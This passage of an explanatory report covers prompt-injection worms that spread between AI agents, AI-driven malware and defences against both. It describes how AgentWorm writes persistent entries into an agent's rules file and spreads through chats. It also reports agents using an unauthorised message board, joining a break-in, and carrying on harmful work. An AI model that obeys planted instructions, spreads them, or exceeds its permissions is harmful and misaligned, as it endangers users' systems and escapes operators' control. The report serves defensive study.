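This outbreak dies out after infecting an average of two systems, including the first. If the assistant passed the instructions on in 60% of its exchanges, R would be 1.5 and the outbreak could keep growing until it ran short of new systems to infect.

### The 2024 demonstrations

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm named after an internet worm of 1988. It targets AI email assistants that search old messages when drafting replies. A stranger sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant's software stores it. When the assistant later retrieves that email, it follows the instructions and copies them into its reply. The recipient's software stores the reply, and the process can repeat.

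According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, Morris II could also steal personal details and send spam, and its instructions could be hidden in an image. The researchers did not test it on a publicly available assistant.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other early experiments. Prompt Infection spread as text between cooperating agents. Agent Smith began with an adversarial image in one simulated agent's memory and spread as agents interacted in pairs. An image gives the attacker an advantage because agents can forward the file unchanged, whereas they often reword text.

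### AgentWorm

In the most detailed experiment so far, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the agent system whose marketplace also hosted the malicious ClawHavoc skills. An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading a file of operating rules, which it treats as authoritative. The worm prompts the agent to add two entries to this file. One makes the agent carry out the attacker's task at the start of every session, and the other makes it share the worm whenever it is active in a group chat.

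The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer. The researchers tried three routes: a link to a web page, a recommendation to install a malicious skill, and a chat message containing the full instructions. They combined each route with each of three tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new orders from the attacker. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart, and passed the worm on.

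The attack succeeded 63% of the time overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers also ran 90 chains to test whether the worm could spread from agent to agent for up to five hops.

| Route | Overall success | Success at each hop in a chain | Average length of chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
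| Chat message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Attacks sent through chat messages had the shortest chains because each agent rewrote the text. An order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions became vaguer, while the skill and the web page stayed the same as they passed from agent to agent.

Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them. In all 90 trials that tested this, the instructions were still in place after five restarts.

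Some of these figures probably overstate the danger. The researchers put the malicious skills in place beforehand, so the 82% does not account for a marketplace detecting and rejecting them. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and resistance to prompt injection varies widely between developers. However, an adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately written system, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

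Blocking unapproved commands stopped the attacker's tasks, but about 70% of agents still passed the worm on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which discards an agent's file changes at the end of a session, gave complete protection. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could analyse had it switched on. But only 14 of the files came from active deployments, so as many as about one in five deployments could plausibly use the sandbox.

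### Projecting an outbreak

Nobody has released AgentWorm among thousands of agents, so Zhang and colleagues used an epidemic model to estimate how far it would spread. In the model, each agent is either infected or susceptible, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. In each interaction cycle, an infected agent meets k others and infects a share s of them, while operators clean a share γ of the infected agents.

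Early in an outbreak, new infections multiply the number of infected agents by 1 + ks in each cycle, and cleaning multiplies it by 1 − γ. The researchers convert these into continuous rates of infection, β, and cleaning, c:

β = ln(1 + ks)

c = −ln(1 − γ)

long-run share infected = 1 − c/β

With five contacts per cycle and 63% success, the infection rate is:

β = ln(1 + 5 × 0.63) = ln(4.15) ≈ 1.42

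If operators clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, c is about 0.051 and the share that stays infected is 1 − 0.051/1.42, or about 96%. If they clean 50%, c is about 0.693 and the share is about 51%. The outbreak dies out only if they clean more than about 76%. At 76%, 100 infected agents become 415 after one round of infection, and cleaning brings the number back to about 100.

The projection covers 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. Starting from one infected agent, with 5% cleaned each cycle, the worm would reach that number in about eight cycles if it kept its initial speed. In practice it would slow down as uninfected agents became scarce. Eight cycles would give people less than a working day to respond if agents interact once an hour, and more than a week if they interact once a day.

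### How much do the assumptions matter?

The 63% success rate is based on up to three attempts on each victim. On the first attempt alone, the average across the five models was about 46%. The table shows the projection with this lower rate and with fewer contacts.

| Contacts per cycle | Success per contact | Infected if 5% cleaned | Infected if 50% cleaned | Cleaning needed to end the outbreak |
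|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 5 | 46% | 96% | 42% | 70% |
| 2 | 63% | 94% | 15% | 56% |
| 1 | 63% | 90% | None | 39% |

At 5% cleaning, nearly all agents stay infected in every row. The 96% figure therefore comes mostly from assuming that operators respond slowly, and it would be almost as high for a much weaker worm.

The calculation assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every agent is equally likely to meet every other agent. Real agents belong to particular companies and chat groups. If the 40,000 agents were in 2,000 separate groups of 20, a worm that started in one group could infect at most 20 agents, unless one of them also belonged to another group. But an agent active in hundreds of groups could spread the worm much faster than the average suggests.

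The equation assumes that all agents are identical and that the worm has a 63% chance of success at every contact. If instead 63% of agents always obeyed and the other 37% never did, the outbreak would start at the same speed but could never infect more than 63% of agents. AgentWorm's repeated attempts suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. With GLM-5, 48% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, three independent attempts would have had an 86% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was only 56%. Many agents that refused once therefore kept refusing.

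The model includes no emergency response. The cleaning rate stays constant however bad the outbreak gets, and cleaned agents remain as vulnerable as before. Real operators would probably react to a visible outbreak, and some would switch on the sandbox. If half of the infected agents were cleaned in each cycle, protecting about 68% of all agents in advance would be enough to prevent an outbreak, but if only 5% were cleaned, more than 98% would need protection.

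The routes through which an attack copies itself most reliably are also the easiest to shut off. A marketplace can delete a malicious skill and a hosting company can take down a web page, although the instructions would still have to be removed from agents that already have them. An attack that spreads through chat has no central source to remove.

A worm may not need to copy itself perfectly to cause an outbreak. With a 74% chance of success at each hop, only about 22% of single chains would complete five hops, but an agent that meets five others would still infect an average of 3.7 of them. Copying errors matter more if they build up. Suppose the original succeeds 63% of the time and each copy is 20% less effective than the one before. The sixth copy would succeed about 17% of the time and infect fewer than one agent per cycle. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle,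 the worm could not sustain itself beyond that point.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a real worm would spread more slowly than theirs, because busy chats would distract agents from its messages and people might notice the messages. Their projection is good evidence that cleaning infected agents slowly is dangerous, but it is not a forecast of how many OpenClaw agents a worm would infect.

### Crossing between platforms

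A worm's instructions can lose their effect when they are summarised or paraphrased as they spread. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to rewrite the instructions until their intent survived these changes. They report that this worked better than unoptimised text, but they are withholding the details while developers fix the flaws.

The researchers tested three unnamed open-source agent systems. They first used a program to search each system's code for places where an agent saves text that it later reads back into its context window. The program found 31 such places across the three systems. The most useful to an attacker were lists of pending tasks that agents check on a schedule. The software presents these lists to the model much as it presents a user's request, so the model is more likely to follow them than to follow background settings. The schedule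 also makes the agent act without anyone sending it a message.

After a single message, the worm made three hops on each system without any human action. It also made three hops along a chain that crossed from one system to another through a shared messaging channel, without being adapted for each system. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the instructions to an agent that could run commands on its computer, and the second agent carried them out with its greater privileges.

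The second condition for a worm is fairly easy to meet. When Zha and Wang stopped agents from writing files, the instructions no longer lasted, but agents could still pass them on in messages. When they disabled messaging instead, the instructions lasted, but agents could no longer pass them on.

Zha and Wang mostly report whether each step worked, not how often. They did report 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both models were old by May 2026. Their study is therefore better evidence that a worm can cross between platforms, while AgentWorm provides more information about how often an infection succeeds.

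OpenAI has found similar behaviour in its own, newer models. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, it used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to search for injections that a model would repeat in its output. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes three of them. The simplest was an email with instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the entire email, so the assistant's reply carried the same instructions to the next reader. Another made an agent delete a report and copy the attack into a file. Both worked on GPT-5.4-mini. The third spread through messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

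These examples are closer to ordinary office work than a group of OpenClaw agents chatting, but they do not show how fast such an attack would spread. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains its models against this kind of injection and expects future versions to resist it better.

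### Malware that uses AI to choose its attacks

News reports also use "AI worm" for malware that runs its own AI model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It uses a language model to decide how to break into computers through ordinary security flaws. Unlike AgentWorm, which spreads as text and subverts its victims' models, this worm uses AI as a weapon and does not need its victims to use AI.

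Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017 and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year, but both relied on a flaw that had had a patch available for months. Guan and colleagues' worm uses an AI model to examine each computer, plan an attack to suit it and try something else if that fails. The model is open and small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it installs another copy of the model there, which then plans attacks for copies of the worm on weaker devices.

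The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

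The worm runs on stolen computers, so each new target costs the attacker almost nothing and even a low success rate can be worthwhile. Model providers could not stop it by closing an account, and training commercial models to resist prompt injection would not affect it.

The experiment shows that such a worm can work, but the conditions were favourable to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the network was deliberately vulnerable, and that isolating infected machines, dividing up networks, cancelling stolen credentials and patching would still interrupt the spread. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts see a reason to panic.

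A worm of this kind may soon be able to run without powerful computers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested whether small models could copy themselves onto cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

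Such a worm would be hard to shut down, but the number of infected devices might take days to double. If that number doubled every three days, the worm would take a month to spread from one device to about 1,000. By comparison, WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

People can also use AI to write a conventional worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) presents a risk model for such worms, covering data-destroying ones similar to WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI, the research organisation that published it, says few such models exist, which makes it hard to infer the likely damage from an AI system's score on a hacking test.

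### Has a worm spread between agents outside the laboratory?

No real-world case had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The 2024 demonstrations, AgentWorm, and the cross-platform worm all ran in simulations or on the researchers' own systems. OpenAI said in September that it had no sign of self-copying injections in any real incident. It published its findings because the type of attack was new, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*.

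The closest real event to a self-spreading attack had no outside attacker. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged information on an unauthorised message board. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A harmful plan spread between agents, but nobody had planted instructions that copied themselves. It is also unclear whether the agents told each other about the board or found it independently.

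Wu and colleagues tested whether agents that rarely start misbehaving will join in once others have. They gave agents 20 tasks in a controlled environment. With normal instructions, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of tasks, depending on the model and set-up. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work already in progress and told the agents to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, which was higher than when they asked the agents directly to do the same harmful thing. However, the record appeared as the agent's own earlier work, and an agent might be more suspicious of a message from a stranger.

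The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against large outbreaks than against small ones, because a worm that infected thousands of agents would leave similar text in thousands of files and messages. Criminals may also have had little reason to build a worm, since malicious skills already let them reach many OpenClaw users.

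## Which defences limit the damage?

Different defences reduce different factors in the harm formula, N × a × h × T. Training and filters lower a, the share of systems on which an attack works. Limits on what an agent may do lower h, the harm to each affected system. Separating customers from one another lowers N, the number of systems within reach. A quick response shortens T, the time the attack lasts.

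Halving an attack's success rate reduces the expected direct harm from one attempt as much as halving the harm a successful attack can do. But limits on permissions are more dependable when the attacker can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and halving the rate to 0.5% only lowers that chance to 91.8%. A $100 limit on payments still applies when an attempt succeeds.

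### Making attacks less likely to work

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by showing it many planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. Customers benefit without doing anything, but the model learns mainly to resist attacks like those used in training.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads incoming text or the main model's output and blocks what looks like an attack. Any company can add one. The main drawback is false alarms, because attacks are rare. If 100 emails in a million are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real.

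Researchers used to test these defences mostly against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used adaptive attackers, who change their approach to suit the defence. Of the 12 published defences they tested, three reworded the prompt, three trained the model, four were filters, and two used a test meant to be secret from the attacker. The attackers were search programs, models trained by trial and error, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

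In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences held attackers to success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Even PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, let 71% of attacks through. The researchers also compared automated search with human competitors on a selection of scenarios. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

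These attackers had favourable conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when they attacked filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop unsophisticated attacks, and most of the malicious instructions that Google found on the public web were crude.

Later studies used weaker attackers and still found a gap. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had six rounds to improve an attack and learned only whether each attempt had worked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attacks with the best adaptive ones against a range of defences for a small model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested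 Progent, which sets rules about which tools an agent may use rather than acting as a filter.

| Source | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign (training) | 2% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 28.0% |
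| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Average of several defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent (tool rules) | 4.2% | 2.6% |

PIGuard did much better in AutoDojo than in the 2025 study. The tests differ in other ways, but a filter is probably safer if attackers can't see its scores or make unlimited attempts. The Progent result is encouraging but comes from testing one small, old model with one handwritten style of attack.

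Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With PIGuard switched on, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the task and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Users can therefore get some protection by giving more precise instructions.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested 21 defence set-ups for agents that use websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback. On average, about 92% of attacks still got the agent to finish a harmful action, such as downloading a file.

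Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for under 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's human competition. The researchers then had a team of AI agents search for new attacks and share notes. Every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini, was less resistant to more capable attacking agents. However, they had switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the model. The planted instructions also asked only for harmless, irrelevant actions, so a model that followed them might still refuse to send out a password.

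### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Rescorla says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by the most serious action it can complete before someone else has to make a decision. In one example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract nobody asked for. The agent's permissions should therefore depend on the task as well as the payment system it can reach.

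A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can contact. For example, OpenClaw's sandbox completely stopped AgentWorm. But a sandbox can't distinguish harmful uses of a permitted action from legitimate ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if email is allowed, a deceived agent can still send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

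Companies can also require a person to approve certain actions. This works best when requests are rare. At 20 seconds each, checking 200 actions a day takes over an hour, and a tired reviewer may stop reading them. Checking only the five most serious takes under two minutes. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer what will change and where any data will go, because reviewers can learn little about the risk from a familiar service's name. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should supply those details, since the coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested used forged data to justify their requests.

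#### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working alone should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An email assistant normally has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from the real mailbox, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. The rule's third property also covers deletions and payments, while its counterpart in Willison's "lethal trifecta" covers only sending information out.

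Bankrbot broke the rule because it acted on public posts, controlled a wallet and could transfer money without asking the wallet's owner. Cline's sorting agent is a harder case because nobody had deliberately given it the publishing credentials, which it could reach only through files it shared with other automated jobs. The rule therefore protects a company only if the company knows everything its agent can reach.

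Meta says that following the rule is not enough by itself. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and an agent with only two of the properties can still give misleading answers.

#### One malicious email in CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) stops untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design, in which one model plans the work without seeing any outside text and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

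Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant, "Summarise this week's supplier emails and send the summary to my manager, Dana." In one of the emails, a stranger has written instructions for the assistant to find the company's contracts and send them to an outside address.

1. The planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
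2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the emails and records where they came from.
3. The reading model summarises the emails. The stranger's text may deceive it, but it has no way to search for contracts or send a message.
4. The software stores the summary under a label. The planning model can refer to the label but never sees the summary, so the stranger's text can't change the program.
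5. Before sending, the software checks the recipient and the contents against the company's policy. Dana's address came from the employee, so the message goes out. If the address had come from one of the emails, the policy could have blocked the message.

The contracts stay where they are, but the stranger may have altered the summary. Dana might read in it, for example, that a supplier has a new bank account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such output can also carry a new prompt injection to a colleague, so Dana's assistant needs its own protection.

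#### The loss of usefulness

According to Narisetty and colleagues, a model using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, compared with 84% without it. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but the model used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Choi and colleagues measured a much larger drop in task completion with CaMeL in its strictest mode.

The loss depends heavily on the agent's tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks involve such a change. The table shows results for agents using GPT-4o, an older model.

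| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool's output | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (a plan that a second model can adjust) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL failed every task because it writes its whole program before reading anything. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" asks outside text to choose the actions, which is exactly what CaMeL prevents. If half of a company's tasks resembled AgentDojo's and half resembled AgentDyn's, CaMeL would complete about 39% of them, and an unprotected agent about 69%. (This is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different models.)

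AgentDyn may make the defences look worse than they would be in an office, because the researchers told agents not to ask the user for confirmation. But it used a fixed kind of attack, so the last column probably understates the danger. Some of the same researchers designed DRIFT, which did best among the defences that blocked most attacks.

A company can recover some of this usefulness by dividing work among agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools only to specific agents can reduce the overall loss of usefulness from controls like CaMeL's. An agent that handles payroll could run under strict rules while another, with no access to payroll, searches the web more freely.

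### Limiting how many systems an attack reaches

A platform can give each customer separate storage, memory and credentials, so an attack on one does not spread to the rest. This kept AgentCorruption within a single customer's account. The separation also has to cover stored tokens, because a thief who obtains one supplier's tokens can enter many customers' accounts, as happened in the Salesloft Drift case.

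Staged updates limit the reach of a bad release. Suppose a provider sends an update to 100 firms, then to 1,000, then to all 10,000, and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault at each of the two early stages. A faulty update then reaches an average of 640 firms instead of 10,000. After its 2024 accident, CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages. The method works less well against a backdoor, which may show no fault until its trigger appears. Staging also delays security fixes, so providers need a faster schedule for fixes that respond to an attack already under way.

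A digital signature lets a computer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Signing would help against a thief who has stolen only the password for publishing a package, as long as the signing key is stored elsewhere and users' computers reject unsigned files. It would not have stopped the altered Amazon Q extension, because the attacker's code entered the project before Amazon built the official release. A signature on a model's weights also cannot show that the training data was clean.

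#### Does a mix of models help?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six main ways groups of agents fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same input. Using a mix of models should make this less likely, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce disruption across real products.

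Dziemian and colleagues' results on how attacks transfer between models suggest that a mix of models may protect customers of a strong model from attacks built on a weak one. Customers of a weak model get much less protection from attacks built on a strong one. Distillation reduces the benefit of a mix because it tends to give models more shared weaknesses.

A single company's risk depends heavily on how it arranges its models. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of deceiving one model and a 5% chance of deceiving another. If each model can open the same database on its own, using both raises the risk to as much as 6%. If the second model has to approve the first one's actions, the risk falls to 0.05% when their failures are independent, but only to 0.8% when 80% of the attacks that deceive the first also deceive the second. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents tend to reinforce each other's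 errors instead of checking them independently.

### Shortening an attack

Defenders have to notice an attack before they can contain it. OpenAI recommends recording who started each task, which agent did it, what tools it used, where data went, who approved it and what changed. These records help investigators distinguish blocked attempts from those that did damage. They can also contain private information, so companies have to limit what they keep and who can read it.

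Stopping an agent may leave behind a token that still works elsewhere, and revoking the token may not stop a task already under way, so an operator needs to do both. Somebody should also check that the old credential no longer works, because it is possible to delete the wrong token, as Cline did. Credentials that expire after an hour also limit the damage, even if nobody notices the theft, unless the thief can renew them.

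Some effects remain after the credentials stop working, such as the instructions that AgentCorruption left in agents' memory. A company may have to restore the memory from a copy made before the attack. To do so, it must know when the attack began, and it loses anything legitimate the agent has stored since. A model provider can go back to an earlier version of a model, though that version may also contain a backdoor from old training data. Neither rollbacks nor central fixes recover stolen data or completed payments.

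A backup provider can keep a product running during an outage, but only if switching to it works. Suppose two providers are each unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours.

| Arrangement | Hours a year without service |
|---|---|
| One provider | 88 |
| Backup that always works, with independent outages | About 1 |
| The same, but a tenth of each provider's outage time has a shared cause | About 9 |
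| Untested backup that works half the time, with independent outages | About 44 |

A company can test whether its backup provider works by occasionally sending it a small share of real traffic. Suppliers that both providers share are harder to discover. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, both relied on Cloudflare.

### Who can apply these defences

| Party | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training against attacks, built-in filters, staged model updates, central fixes and rollback |
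| Platform operator | Separation of customers, sandboxes, narrow default permissions, revoking credentials |
| Deploying organisation | Permissions for each task, the rule of two, human approval, monitoring, tested backups |
| Regulator | Minimum security standards, incident reporting, data on how many organisations depend on each provider |

The party best placed to prevent an attack may not bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard would cost a provider $2 million a year and save its customers $10 million. If the provider would bear only a tenth of those losses, through refunds and lost business, the safeguard would save it $1 million, so the provider would have no financial reason to buy it. A contract that made the provider pay for more of the damage would change that, but small customers can rarely negotiate one.

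Customers also find it hard to reward good security. A defence can stop almost every attack on a fixed list and still fail against attackers who adapt to it, and few buyers can test for this. But they notice straight away when an agent refuses a task or keeps asking for approval. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less supervised tools.

OpenAI's guide also says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. That is reasonable for permissions, which the customer sets, but less so for weaknesses inside a model that the customer can't inspect. OpenAI sells such models, so it benefits from making customers responsible for those weaknesses.

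### What EU and US law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main model security duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these developers to carry out adversarial testing, protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

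Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist data poisoning and inputs crafted to mislead them, among other attacks. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. An ordinary AI office assistant usually does not count as high-risk.

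Other EU laws cover some of the gaps. The NIS2 directive requires many important organisations, including cloud providers, to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has set a similar deadline for makers of software products whose flaws attackers are exploiting. The financial-sector law DORA requires banks and insurers to test their continuity plans and to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. These requirements come closest to a legal duty to have a tested backup for an AI model.

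In the United States, state laws impose the most specific duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Federal duties mostly apply to the victim. A listed company, for instance, must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

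Many attacks on AI models would fall outside the rules written for AI. California's law covers tampering with a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and a prompt injection doesn't change the weights. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a day-long outage might not count. An attack that cost 10,000 small firms $500 each might also not be covered, because no single loss would look serious. Privacy laws would require reports if the attacker took personal data, but each firm would report separately, and the reports might not identify the model the firms had in common.

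Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires providers to release updates in stages, test filters against adaptive attackers or tell regulators how many organisations depend on each model.

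## Which services could be disrupted, and how likely is it?

An attack on an AI model disrupts a service only if the model can do something important before a person or a conventional control stops it. Services differ widely in how much they let a model do unchecked. The table gives typical arrangements, though these vary between companies.

| Service | What AI may do without approval | What an attacker could change | Conventional safeguards |
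|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Answer customers, sort documents and, for some private investors, trade | News, market data, payment details | Payment and position limits, fraud checks, trading pauses |
| Power and industrial control | Forecast demand, flag faults, advise operators | Sensor readings, maintenance records, the advice itself | Automatic circuit protection, safety shutdowns, manual control |
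| Transport and robotics | Drive robotaxis, move warehouse robots | Road signs, camera images, commands | Emergency stops, speed limits, collision sensors |
| Health and public services | Draft notes and letters, answer calls, sort cases | Patient records, scans, applicants' documents | Dose limits, pharmacists' checks, signatures, appeals |

### Finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives unusually detailed figures on what firms let AI do. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). At 46% of firms, some agents could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents to trade,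 start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, appears to contradict this. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, which is about 58% of the financial firms surveyed. Both surveys could be right, because "autonomy" can mean anything from sending a reminder to moving money.

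Private investors may be taking more risk than banks. The American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

#### Misleading many traders at once

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which all the AI traders read the same false commentary. The market had one asset, whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the simulation and fell to $90 at two-thirds. Traders saw a noisy estimate of this value, and their orders moved the price.

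As a baseline, the researchers filled the market with "noise traders", programs that buy and sell at random. They then replaced some or all of these with copies of one language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured error as the average gap between the price and the true value.

With honest information, the language models improved the market. The pricing error fell steadily as their share of traders grew, reaching between $1.33 and $2.10 when no other AI or noise traders remained. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each of 100 rounds, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. This time the error grew with the models' share and reached five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, fewer than if it had traded at random. Vague, mixed comments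 did not have this effect.

This is an extreme test. A real attacker would have to control nearly all the commentary that the traders read and keep that control for a long time.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether using more providers would help. Seven models each made trading decisions in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs matched more closely, but whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. They conclude that adding providers does not remove the main cause of the correlation, which they link to capability. In their data, averaging across models could remove at most about half of the variance in the remainders, however many models were used.

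The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven includes only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. None of the simulated markets mixed providers either.

#### A fake headline

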